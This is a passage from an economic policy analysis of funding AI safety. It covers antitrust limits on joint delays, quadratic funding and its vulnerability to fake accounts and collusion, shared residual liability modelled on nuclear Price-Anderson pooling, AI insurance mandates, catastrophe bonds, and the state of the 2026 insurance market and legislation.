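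An agreement between competitors to delay their products restricts output, and American courts often condemn such restrictions without considering their purpose. A safety motive may not be much of a defence. In 1978 a society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding led to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and, in effect, told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. A short delay to fix a specific security problem might fare better than a general slowdown, but it would still be legally risky. European law has an explicit exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable.

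Antitrust law therefore discourages the features that make an assurance contract effective. Anthropic can announce its own policy with relatively little risk, because the Sherman Act's ban on joint restraints applies only when there is an agreement. If Anthropic and its competitors named one another, chose a common trigger and promised to delay together, their pledge would be more credible, but it would also look much more like a cartel. Even a public invitation to act together can create legal risk, since American regulators have pursued companies that invited rivals to raise prices. A president's signature on an accord does not by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law.

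Legislation would avoid most of this problem, because companies that slow down to obey a law have not conspired. Amodei's outline for a federal law includes testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. A narrower law could leave the promises voluntary and protect companies that made them under government supervision.

### Who would pay the bonus

The organiser of a test suite can pay the bonus from its own profit. If it can build the suite for $80,000 and collect $90,000, it earns $10,000 from a successful drive. The most it can owe after a failed one is $9,000, when nine deployers have signed and one has refused. Even if every failure cost that much, it would break even by succeeding a little less than half the time.

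Cason and colleagues made a similar calculation from their experiment. If the target had been 10 percent above the organiser's costs, the organiser would have earned an average of 16.4 experimental dollars per campaign with early bonuses, 15.4 with no bonus, and 3.1 with bonuses available throughout the campaign. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much, but it suggests that early bonuses can pay for themselves.

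Nobody earns a profit by organising a delay, so a bonus for restraint would have to come from a government, a charity or the developers themselves. It could also be very large. Suppose a joint delay would cost each of five developers $2 billion, and the bonus is 20 percent, as in the laboratory. If four sign and one refuses, the sponsor owes the four a total of $1.6 billion, about 160 times the size of the AI Safety Fund that several developers support. Those four companies would then be free to resume the race, and some might have signed only because they expected a rival to refuse. A much smaller bonus might be enough if all the developers stood to gain from the delay. Matching funds also reward contributors, with the advantage that they pay out when people give rather than when they fail to agree.

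## Quadratic funding of safety work

Charities and governments often match donations at a more or less arbitrary ratio. In 2018, for example, New York City matched small gifts to political candidates six to one. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed a rule, now known as quadratic funding, in which the ratio depends on how many people give and how much. In theory, the rule leads self-interested people to fund a public good at exactly the right level.

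### The rule and its proof

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the donations and F is the project's total funding. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives 100² = $10,000, of which a matching fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives 10² = $100 and the matching fund pays nothing.

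To see why this should work, suppose that donor i values the project at Vᵢ(F) dollars when its funding is F, and let S be the sum of the square roots. One more dollar from donor i raises F by S/√cᵢ dollars, so raising F by one dollar costs that donor √cᵢ/S. A self-interested donor keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth just what it costs:

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S

The right-hand sides sum to one across all donors, because S is the sum of the square roots. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly one dollar to everyone combined, which is Samuelson's condition for the best supply of a public good.

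The rule also gives people a strong reason to contribute. If 999 people have given $1 each, a dollar from one more person adds $1,999 to the project's funding.

The proof assumes that donors know how much everyone else values the project, and that each acts alone and for personal benefit. It also assumes that each additional dollar does less good than the last, that the matching fund pays whatever the formula requires, and that raising the fund's money costs nothing and does not affect what people give.

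### What the matching fund has to pay

In the earlier example, ten equal stakeholders acting alone would spend $3.2 billion on preventing a catastrophe, although $7.8 billion would be best. Under quadratic funding, each stakeholder can add a dollar of safety spending by contributing ten cents, which matches their share of the benefit, so together they reach $7.8 billion. But each gives only $78 million, and the matching fund has to supply the other $7 billion.

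A fixed match of nine dollars for every dollar would lead to the same total, but the quadratic rule doesn't require anyone to know the right ratio beforehand.

If the ten stakeholders had to fill the matching fund themselves, each would owe another $700 million. They would all still be better off than when acting alone, but each would prefer that the others pay. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (Freitas, 2023) concludes that the rule is a way for a funder who already has the money for a public good to find out how much people value it.

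Since few funders can promise unlimited money, Buterin and colleagues also describe a capped version:

F = α·S² + (1 − α)·C

where C is the total that donors give and α, between 0 and 1, is low enough to keep the match within budget. When a project has many donors, its funding stops at a point where another dollar would still be worth about 1/α dollars to them together. If α is 0.1, that is $10.

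The table applies both versions to the ten stakeholders and compares the results with direct government spending of the same amount. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Given by stakeholders | Government or matching money | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside money | 3.2 | none | 3.2 |
| Small budget, spent directly | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Small budget, used as a capped match (α = 0.1) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
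| Large budget, spent directly | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Large budget, used as a full match | 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

A small government budget achieves more when it matches stakeholders' contributions than when the government spends it directly, because direct spending crowds out those contributions. If the budget were large enough to fund the full match, the government could get most of the benefit by spending the money directly, provided it knew which safety work to fund.

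Buterin and colleagues argue that a capped fund still divides its money among projects about as well as possible. But Pasquini (2020) argues in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that an extra dollar may be worth much more to one project's supporters than to another's, especially if the fund is small compared with what the full formula would require. Pasquini's *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) finds that a limited fund can be allocated efficiently if donors are fully informed, although some gifts might then raise a project's funding by less than the donor gave.

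### When donors have to guess

A donor's best gift under quadratic funding usually depends on what others give, and donors who don't know how others value a project have to guess. *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) shows that quadratic funding is then efficient only in special cases. In the family of examples the paper studies most closely, it is efficient only if doubling a project's funding lowers the value of the next dollar by 29 percent. In that case, a donor's best gift does not depend on other people's gifts, so a wrong guess does no harm.

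The quadratic funding rule can be compared with a planner who knows only how common high and low valuations are and picks one budget on that basis. If doubling the funding lowers the value of the next dollar by 16 percent, the rule wastes about a quarter as much as the planner in a large group. If doubling the funding halves that value, the two do about equally well. If it lowers the value by 65 percent, the rule wastes nearly four times as much as the planner in a group of 200.

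In the catastrophe example, doubling safety spending from $3.9 billion to $7.8 billion lowers the value of the next dollar by 86 percent. If returns to real safety work diminish this steeply, an agency with a rough idea of what people want might choose a better budget than thousands of donors would. A real agency may know less than the planner in the model, or have other aims.

### One donor with a hundred names

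The single donor who gave $100 could instead open 100 accounts and give $1 from each. The project would then receive $10,000. A donor who owns the project would gain $9,900, all of it from the matching fund.

A cap reduces the theft but does not stop it. With α at 0.1, the same 100 accounts bring in $1,090, for a profit of $990. Buterin and colleagues calculate that such a fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities, here more than ten, but they leave out the unmatched part of their formula. With that part included, even two accounts that give $1 each bring in $2.20, for a profit of $0.20.

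Buterin and colleagues say that quadratic funding cannot start without effective identity checks. They also recommend auditing small groups that receive a lot of money, with penalties much larger than the possible gain. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* describes rounds that matched only donations above $1 from people who had collected enough evidence that they were real and unique. AI agents make such checks more important because one owner can run thousands of them.

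Identity checks also exclude honest donors who fail them or don't bother to complete them. Because their gifts aren't matched, these donors again have little reason to give.

### Donors who act together

Real people can cheat too, by colluding. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project that splits its income equally among them. With α at 0.1, the project receives $1.09 million, so each member gets back $10,900. But each member has an incentive to free-ride on the others, because secretly paying nothing saves $1,000 and reduces that member's payout by only $208.

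This protection weakens when the same people meet repeatedly. Pasquini shows that two project owners can keep funding each other's projects because either can punish a partner who stops. Without a cap on matching funds, someone who divides a budget among 25 other projects gains if more than 20 percent of their owners contribute in return. If the fund can pay only a twentieth of what the formula requires, about 60 percent must do so.

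Altruism among donors can distort quadratic funding as much as collusion can. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that the rule overfunds a project when donors care about one another's benefits. In the earlier example, a million altruists count other people's losses at a tenth of their full value. If each gave about three cents, the formula would set safety spending at nearly $31 billion, four times the optimal amount. If the fund were capped, projects with many altruistic donors would instead take money from other projects.

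Miller and colleagues designed a variant that provides less matching money for donations from connected donors. Under the ordinary rule, each pair of people who each give $1 adds $2 to the match, and 100 people form 4,950 pairs. The variant counts pairs of groups instead, and ignores anyone who belongs to both groups in a pair. The table shows its effect before any cap, assuming that each donor belongs to one group.

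| Groups among 100 donors of $1 | Match | Project receives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of one | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Ten groups of ten | $900 | $1,000 |
| Two groups of fifty | $100 | $200 |
| One group of 100 | nothing | $100 |

If the software recognises the fraudster's 100 accounts as one group, they earn nothing. But it is difficult to decide who belongs in the same group. Gitcoin's *WTF is Cluster Matching QF* points out that colleagues at the same company have real accounts but are not fully independent of each other.

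Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform mainly for open-source software, has little information about its donors, so the variant treats everyone who gave to a project as a group. A person who gives to only one project therefore adds nothing to its match. Projects also get a smaller match when their donors independently reach the same good judgment, as one organiser complained to Miller and colleagues. This could be a serious drawback in AI safety if well-informed donors tend to choose the same few projects.

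Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer organisers. All eight thought the variant distributed money better than the original rule, which six had criticised for rewarding popularity, but four worried that smaller and less predictable matches would discourage people from taking part. Of the 38 Gitcoin rounds held after the variant was introduced in late 2023, 32 used it or a blend of the two rules. In simulations with 25 donors, the variant produced at least as much total benefit as the original. Miller and colleagues were judging their own design, and they interviewed no Gitcoin employees, donors or grant recipients.

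### Results from real rounds

Freitas reports that Gitcoin had distributed over $50 million through quadratic funding by 2023. The table covers five rounds, with figures from Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Pasquini's data, Gitcoin's *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Retrospective* and a summary by Giveth, which ran two of Gitcoin's rounds in 2025.

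| Round | Donors | Donated | Matching fund | Match per dollar donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin round 3 (2019) | 477 | $163,279 | $100,000 | $0.61 |
| Gitcoin round 6 | 1,526 | $227,847 | $175,000 | $0.77 |
| Gitcoin round 7 (2020) | 1,234 | about $210,000 | about $500,000 | $2.40 |
| OpenCivics research round | 141 | $3,779 | $38,750 | $10.30 |
| Giveth round (October 2025) | 328 | $6,918 | $100,000 | $14.50 |

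In the two smallest rounds, most of the money that donors directed came from other people. Gifts were often tiny even in large rounds. Gitcoin's eighteenth round raised $680,000 from 328,000 contributions, or about $2 each.

In round 8, held in December 2020, the full formula required about 50 times the available matching funds in two of the main categories and 120 times in another. During round 7, sponsors unexpectedly added 25 percent to the fund for three categories, but Pasquini found no increase in individual gifts. The formula already required so much more than the fund held that the extra money hardly changed the match.

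Figures for cheating are scarcer. Pasquini found that at least 20 percent of gifts from project teams to other projects led to a gift in return. This might be collusion, but people in a small field may also like each other's work. Avalanche's *Announcing Round #1 Results* reports that a manual check of a round on that blockchain network found no fake donors. The organisers then dropped their identity requirement, which had made little difference to the results, and discounted gifts from coordinated donors.

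These rounds show that organisers can run the system and that people will take part, but not whether it funded better projects than a committee would have chosen with the same money.

### A round that included AI safety

At least one quadratic funding round has been open to AI safety groups. In August 2024, the funding platform Manifund began a $200,000 round for projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, an anonymous donor supplied the money. Half went to community members, who could each direct between $100 and $800 to projects they valued, and the other half was the matching fund.

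Eligible projects included AI Safety Camp, which trains researchers, and the information site AISafety.com. Manifund lists 340 participants and 79 grants. It gives a total of $978,000, which is far more than the round's budget and probably includes other money. Figures for how much of the matching funds went to AI safety are hard to find.

The round was a weak test of the theory because participants were mostly giving away money they could not keep, so they had no private cost to weigh against the benefit. Manifund also suggested rewarding projects for value participants had already received, and the round was for community projects in general, not technical research. Some participants still put care into their choices. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes two partners who spent a couple of date nights reviewing projects and dividing up $600.

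The prediction market Manifold tried quadratic funding for charities in 2022 and dropped it. In a comment on Freitas's essay, a Manifold team member wrote that the rule had neither encouraged donations much nor allocated the money especially well. Manifund has nevertheless offered to run a similar round for technical AI safety if a funder is interested.

### How well the rule suits AI safety

Quadratic funding fits open-source safety tools best. A company that uses a free test suite or a public database of AI failures has some idea of what the tool is worth to it and can give accordingly. These tools also resemble the software that Gitcoin already funds.

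Donors would find it harder to choose between research projects. The organisers Miller and colleagues interviewed said people lacked the time to read every proposal and tended to pick projects they already knew, which favoured projects with good marketing. Donors considering a new method of detecting deception by AI systems would have to judge whether it was likely to work and whether it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

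Buterin and colleagues consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, by subtracting the square roots of their payments from the sum. This would let people oppose projects they think are harmful, but wealthy opponents could also use it to defund projects that many people support. If 100 people gave $1 each to an auditor of AI companies, a company could cut the auditor's funding from $10,000 to $2,500 by paying $2,500, or to zero by paying $10,000. Manifund was leaning against negative votes in its own round, partly because they might cause drama.

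Many people at risk from AI, most clearly future people, cannot donate at all. People with little money also have little influence, and those who do not use AI may never hear of the fund. Buterin and colleagues set inequality aside by assuming that society has already distributed wealth fairly. Altruistic donors could give on behalf of the people left out, but the formula responds to the number of altruists as well as how much they care, so it could easily produce far too much funding or take money from other good projects.

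Quadratic funding suits restraint least because there is no obvious recipient to pay. A fund could pay AI developers to delay risky training runs, but that would reward companies for threatening to race. Compensating the five developers in the earlier example for a joint delay would also cost $10 billion, and the fund would still need inspectors.

Whoever fills the matching fund will usually want to decide which projects can take part. Buterin and colleagues expect a philanthropist to insist on an approval process. A central authority would then decide what counts as safety work, even if thousands of people divided up the money afterwards.

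### Experts and payment after results

Most shared funds for AI safety rely on expert review rather than quadratic funding. The UK's AISI received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. Reviewers can examine methods that most donors would not understand. Manifund objects that a few grantmakers make most of the decisions in its field and may miss what people closer to the projects know.

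The quadratic rule would make little sense for a panel of experts. If three experts each assign $10,000 to a project, it receives $90,000, and if six do, it receives $360,000. Agreement among more experts justifies greater confidence, but as Freitas points out, there is no good reason for it to increase the grant by exactly this much. Experts who spend a foundation's money also aren't risking their own, which is supposed to keep donors honest. Freitas thinks voting would suit grantmaking better.

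Another option is to give several experts their own budgets. Manifund lists $115,000 from four such people, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, for Apart Research, which helps newcomers to AI safety produce published research. One well-informed person can then keep a good project funded without persuading a committee or a crowd, but can also make an expensive mistake.

Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful, so judges do not have to predict which projects will succeed. The blockchain network Optimism has used it to fund public goods. Judges can still collude under some voting rules. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates that under quadratic voting, two judges with different favourite projects can each gain 41 percent more voting power by splitting their votes equally between both projects.

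Paying for AI safety work after it produces results would work best where the results are visible, as with a test suite that many companies have adopted. Work that prevents a catastrophe is much harder to reward, because nobody can be sure the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Researchers also need salaries before they have results, so someone has to lend them money against a prize that may never come.

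## Mandatory pooling of catastrophic risk

Companies can choose whether to take part in assurance contracts and quadratic funding. Compulsory pooling legally requires each AI developer to pay part of the damage that any other developer causes.

### What each firm stands to lose

Suppose five developers are each worth $400 billion, and one of them causes a disaster that costs $1.6 trillion. Under ordinary liability, that developer loses its entire $400 billion, the other four pay nothing, and the victims bear the remaining $1.2 trillion. In a compulsory pool, the other four cover that remainder by paying $300 billion each, and the victims get full compensation.

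The pool strengthens the case for only some kinds of safety work. The table shows what one firm saves on average from work that lowers a firm's chance of causing this disaster by one in 10,000.

| Whose chance falls | Saving to the firm without a pool | Saving to the firm in a pool | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $40 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| One rival's | nothing | $30 million | $160 million |
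| All five firms' | $40 million | $160 million | $800 million |

Pooling gives a firm no extra reason to be careful with its own systems, because a firm that causes a catastrophe loses its whole $400 billion with or without the pool. But each of its four rivals gains $30 million when the firm becomes safer. Together the five companies gain $160 million, which equals the improvement's value to the world. They could in principle agree to make every improvement that is worth its cost, and five companies can negotiate more easily than millions of potential victims.

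Shared research benefits the most from pooling. In the earlier contribution model, with a 1 percent chance of disaster spread equally over the five firms, no firm would fund it without a pool, because the first dollar would return only 40 cents to the firm that spent it. In the pool, the first dollar returns $1.60, and spending rises to about $940 million. This is still less than a quarter of the optimal $4.2 billion, because each firm gets only a fifth of the benefit and can free ride on the other four.

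The same thing could happen with inspections. If inspecting one developer costs $50 million and lowers its chance of disaster by one in 10,000, the inspection is worth $120 million to the other four together but only $30 million to each, so none of them would pay for it alone. They would need to share the cost, and mandatory membership helps here too, because a developer cannot leave the pool without leaving the industry. The voluntary agreements that Dixit and Olson analyze break down because a party can leave and still benefit.

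### Friedman's shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a pool of this kind for the companies that build the most advanced models. The idea comes from the American state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurer fails, using money from the surviving insurers. If an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other companies would owe the rest.

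The trigger matters most for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others will bear part of a loss. Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the culprit has spent everything it has. The culprit therefore loses as much as it would without the pool. If rivals instead had to cover all damage above $100 billion, the culprit in the $1.6 trillion disaster would lose $100 billion and each rival would lose $375 billion. The culprit would then have only a quarter as much reason to be careful as it would under the exhaustion threshold.

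Friedman nevertheless sees a case for a lower threshold. The failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous competitor. The law could set the threshold at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's capacity to pay, or let an official decide. It could limit the resulting moral hazard by making the rivals' money a loan that the company has to repay, and by denying the company government grants and legal protections.

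Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. If the four paying companies have equal risk weights, they owe $300 billion each. If one of them halves its weight, it owes about $171 billion and the others owe about $343 billion each. This is a large reward for becoming safer if the weights measure safety. But Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mainly measure the scale of a business. A company with much better security but equally large models would save nothing. A useful formula would also have to reflect the results of audits or safety tests.

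Friedman expects companies in the pool to monitor one another, share alignment methods and agree on common precautions. They might also form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), as many large American law firms have done. Friedman thinks agreements made genuinely for safety would probably survive antitrust review, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

Friedman also points out that ordinary liability already creates moral hazard, since a company that cannot pay for the damage it causes leaves the cost with its victims. Pooling moves that cost to rivals, who have more power than victims to prevent the damage. Rivals who suspect that a company has become reckless have even more reason to pressure it.

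A developer in the pool cannot enter a competitor's data centre or order it to stop a training run, and a company may refuse an inspection to protect its trade secrets. A statute would have to give the pool rights of access and a penalty it could impose before a disaster happens. Pooling also does not reduce the rewards for winning the race, and in Gan's scenario those rewards alone were enough to produce a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.

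The arrangement depends on courts finding whoever caused the harm liable. Friedman accepts this. In comments to a Californian policy group, Weil and Arnold (2025) likewise argue that without liability, companies have little to insure against and do not bear the costs they impose.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power companies have shared liability for one another's accidents for half a century. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, and the government promised to cover losses beyond that coverage. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's promise with payments from the operators.

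Coverage now has two layers. The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes a retrospective premium, which is charged only after the accident. The premium is up to about $158 million for each of the operator's reactors, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor in a year, so a full payment would take more than six years. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total roughly $16 billion.

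Peer inspection came later, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect its members' plants, and shares its ratings with the members' chief executives. Reddy, in a short essay on lessons from nuclear power for AI, attributes the institute partly to operators realising that another company's negligence could cost them money.

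The retrospective premium was probably not the main reason the companies set up a common inspectorate. Congress had approved the premium just over three years before the accident, and they had not set one up in that time. The sums were also modest. If each of the other 94 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the whole pool, the expected cost to the owner of one reactor would be about $1.5 million a year at today's amounts. Fear that another meltdown would close every plant, or lead to much stricter regulation, must have been a strong motive. AI developers might share that fear, but they would have to feel it before a disaster.

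The insurance layer's effect is better documented. American Nuclear Insurers, which supplies the compulsory policies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those it rates riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with the institute's private safety index. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

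Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because it caps the industry's liability. Above the two layers, victims depend on Congress to approve any further compensation. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or about twelve times the American pool. An operator that pays no premium for losses beyond $16 billion has no financial reason to prevent losses above that sum. The value of the cap depends on how likely such accidents are, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The same cap could be a much larger subsidy for AI, where the worst losses could be much larger and some experts consider them much more likely.

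### When insurers reduce harm

Buying insurance normally weakens a company's reason to be careful, since the insurer will pay. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when that happens and finds many cases in which insurers achieve little, even though its author, Cristian Trout, has an interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

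Insurance improves safety most when it covers rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish a company for small faults in its products, which leaves less for an insurer to correct. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes appears to make companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce accidents.

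The type of insurer also matters. Most of the success stories involve mutuals, whose owners gain directly when accidents fall. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do well. Competing insurers face a free-rider problem of their own. They have less reason to fund safety research because a rival can offer a lower premium to the customers they have made safer. A single insurer may therefore do more.

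Insurers can also reduce what they pay without making anybody safer. When a company is liable only if it was negligent, its insurer may find it cheaper to prepare a legal defence than to prevent accidents. A lone insurer might even resist better safety standards, since courts often judge negligence by industry standards. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, removes most of these temptations.

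Trout would make developers strictly liable for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from other companies in the supply chain. It would also be capped to make it easier to insure. Only the few frontier AI companies would have to buy insurance, and each policy would have to cover at least $2 billion. The insurer could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or similar dangers.

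The law would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer that insured itself would keep the risk within the company and escape outside inspection. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual to obtain cover. If they failed to, it could compel insurers to supply the policies jointly, as an association of insurers does for nuclear reactors. Trout prefers the mutual because developers could lend it engineers and would share in any savings from fewer accidents.

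Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of coverage might cost 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout each year, and that few insurers would offer more than $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

Trout contrasts this with a law that requires many companies to buy cheap policies of about $100 million against all kinds of AI accident. Insurers would compete to sell them, exclude catastrophes and wait to learn the risk from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Such a law would do little about the dangers that the market neglects most, although it could look stricter because it covered more companies.

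Even $2 billion is a tiny part of a $1.6 trillion disaster. Trout does not expect insurance to fix the problem of limited assets at the largest companies, which could pay a $20 billion claim without help. Trout hopes that an insurer with money at stake would inspect them, fund shared research and make them take account of dangers that optimistic founders dismiss.

### Layers and catastrophe bonds

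In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fell short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would provide reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the rest. Companies would have to meet changing safety standards to remain eligible. Stetler expects the scheme to improve incentives and produce information that regulators lack.

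The order of the layers in Stetler's scheme weakens it as a remedy for free riding. Under Price-Anderson, other operators pay when the losses from an accident exceed the first insurance policy. In Stetler's scheme, other developers share the smaller losses and the government takes over for the largest, so a developer has less financial reason to worry about a rival that might cause a catastrophe. Much also depends on how companies pay into the pool. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds such as the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax per barrel and does not charge careful companies less.

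*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a yearly return called a coupon. If no catastrophe occurred before the bond ended, investors would get their money back. Otherwise the entity would use some or all of it to pay for the damage.

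There are several ways to decide when the investors lose their money:

- A court awards damages. This is accurate but slow, and victims might wait years.
- Something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. Payment is fast, but the chosen measure may not match the damage.
- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer then shares the consequences with careful ones.

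Reti and Weil suggest combining measurable failures with court findings of liability. A failure might move the money into escrow, and a court's finding would release it to the victims.

The proposed coupon is based on the assumption that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want an extra four to six times that amount, or 8 to 12 percent, for taking on such an uncertain risk. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Legal requirements and growing confidence might raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

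Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety, so that careful companies paid less. This incentive would be weak at first. Lowering the coupon on a $100 million bond from 14 to 10 percent would save $4 million a year, while Anthropic spent billions on research and development in half a year. The proposal may be more useful as a source of information. Developers would have to disclose enough for investors to judge them, and if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than the developers had assumed.

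Unlike hurricane bonds, these bonds would lose money just when many of their investors' other investments were falling, because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to crash. Some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but most would probably demand a higher return.

### The market and the law in 2026

Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from some policies in 2026, and that state officials had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. The broadest wording, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers that file for an exclusion don't have to use it, and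 AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked for them.

Many older insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a July report by authors from AIUC, other insurance businesses, AI companies and research groups, attributes more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents to such policies. The report warns that insurers may repeat their costly confusion over cyberattacks, when they discovered they had covered losses they never priced.

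Specialist insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC also requires its customers to pass independent tests every quarter, which is closer to the role that advocates of compulsory insurance want insurers to play. The insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June. These policies could compensate a business for losses caused by a faulty chatbot, but could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

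AI developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had also not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

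The leading American bills do not require developers to carry insurance. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that it does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, and says an amendment could link the audits to insurance.

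Weil takes as a model Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned. An insurer that misjudges an AI developer also loses its own money, while an auditor risks mainly its reputation and licence. CSIS views licensed auditors more favourably and responds that the strongest state proposals would bar their staff from holding shares in the companies they check. The CSIS report was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that licensing model.

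The history of cyber insurance supports Weil's side less than the history of fire insurance does. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked customers' security superficially and often reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. Weil accepts that it is not enough for the insurer to bear the risk. Customers must also bear part of each loss, and the insurer needs enough capital to pay.

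CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, with layers like those for nuclear reactors. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry pool, then the government. CSIS cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with roughly $500 million of private insurance and a pool in the low tens of billions. It wants a national database of AI incidents first, so that Congress has some evidence for setting the amounts. It also wants the law to define in advance which events count, because insurers and the drug company Merck fought for years over whether a cyberattack was an act of war.

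The next table applies the main proposals to the $1.6 trillion disaster, with amounts in billions of dollars. The last arrangement assumes a $30 billion pool and a law that, like the one for reactors, caps developers' liability at the size of the pool.

| Arrangement | AI developers pay | Insurers or investors pay | Victims or taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 400 | none | 1,200 |
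| Shared residual liability | 1,600 | none | none |
| $2 billion compulsory policy, liability uncapped | 400 | 2 | 1,198 |
| $500 million of catastrophe bonds | 400 | 0.5 | 1,199.5 |
| Layered backstop, liability capped | 30 | 0.5 | 1,569.5 |

A backstop with capped liability would make compensation more certain, but developers would pay less than a tenth of what the culprit alone would lose today. CSIS recommends that federal money be used only after industry capital runs out, so that companies keep a stake in prevention, but it does not say that Congress should cap liability. If Congress did, the amount the industry had to cover first would largely determine whether the scheme remedied free riding or became another subsidy.

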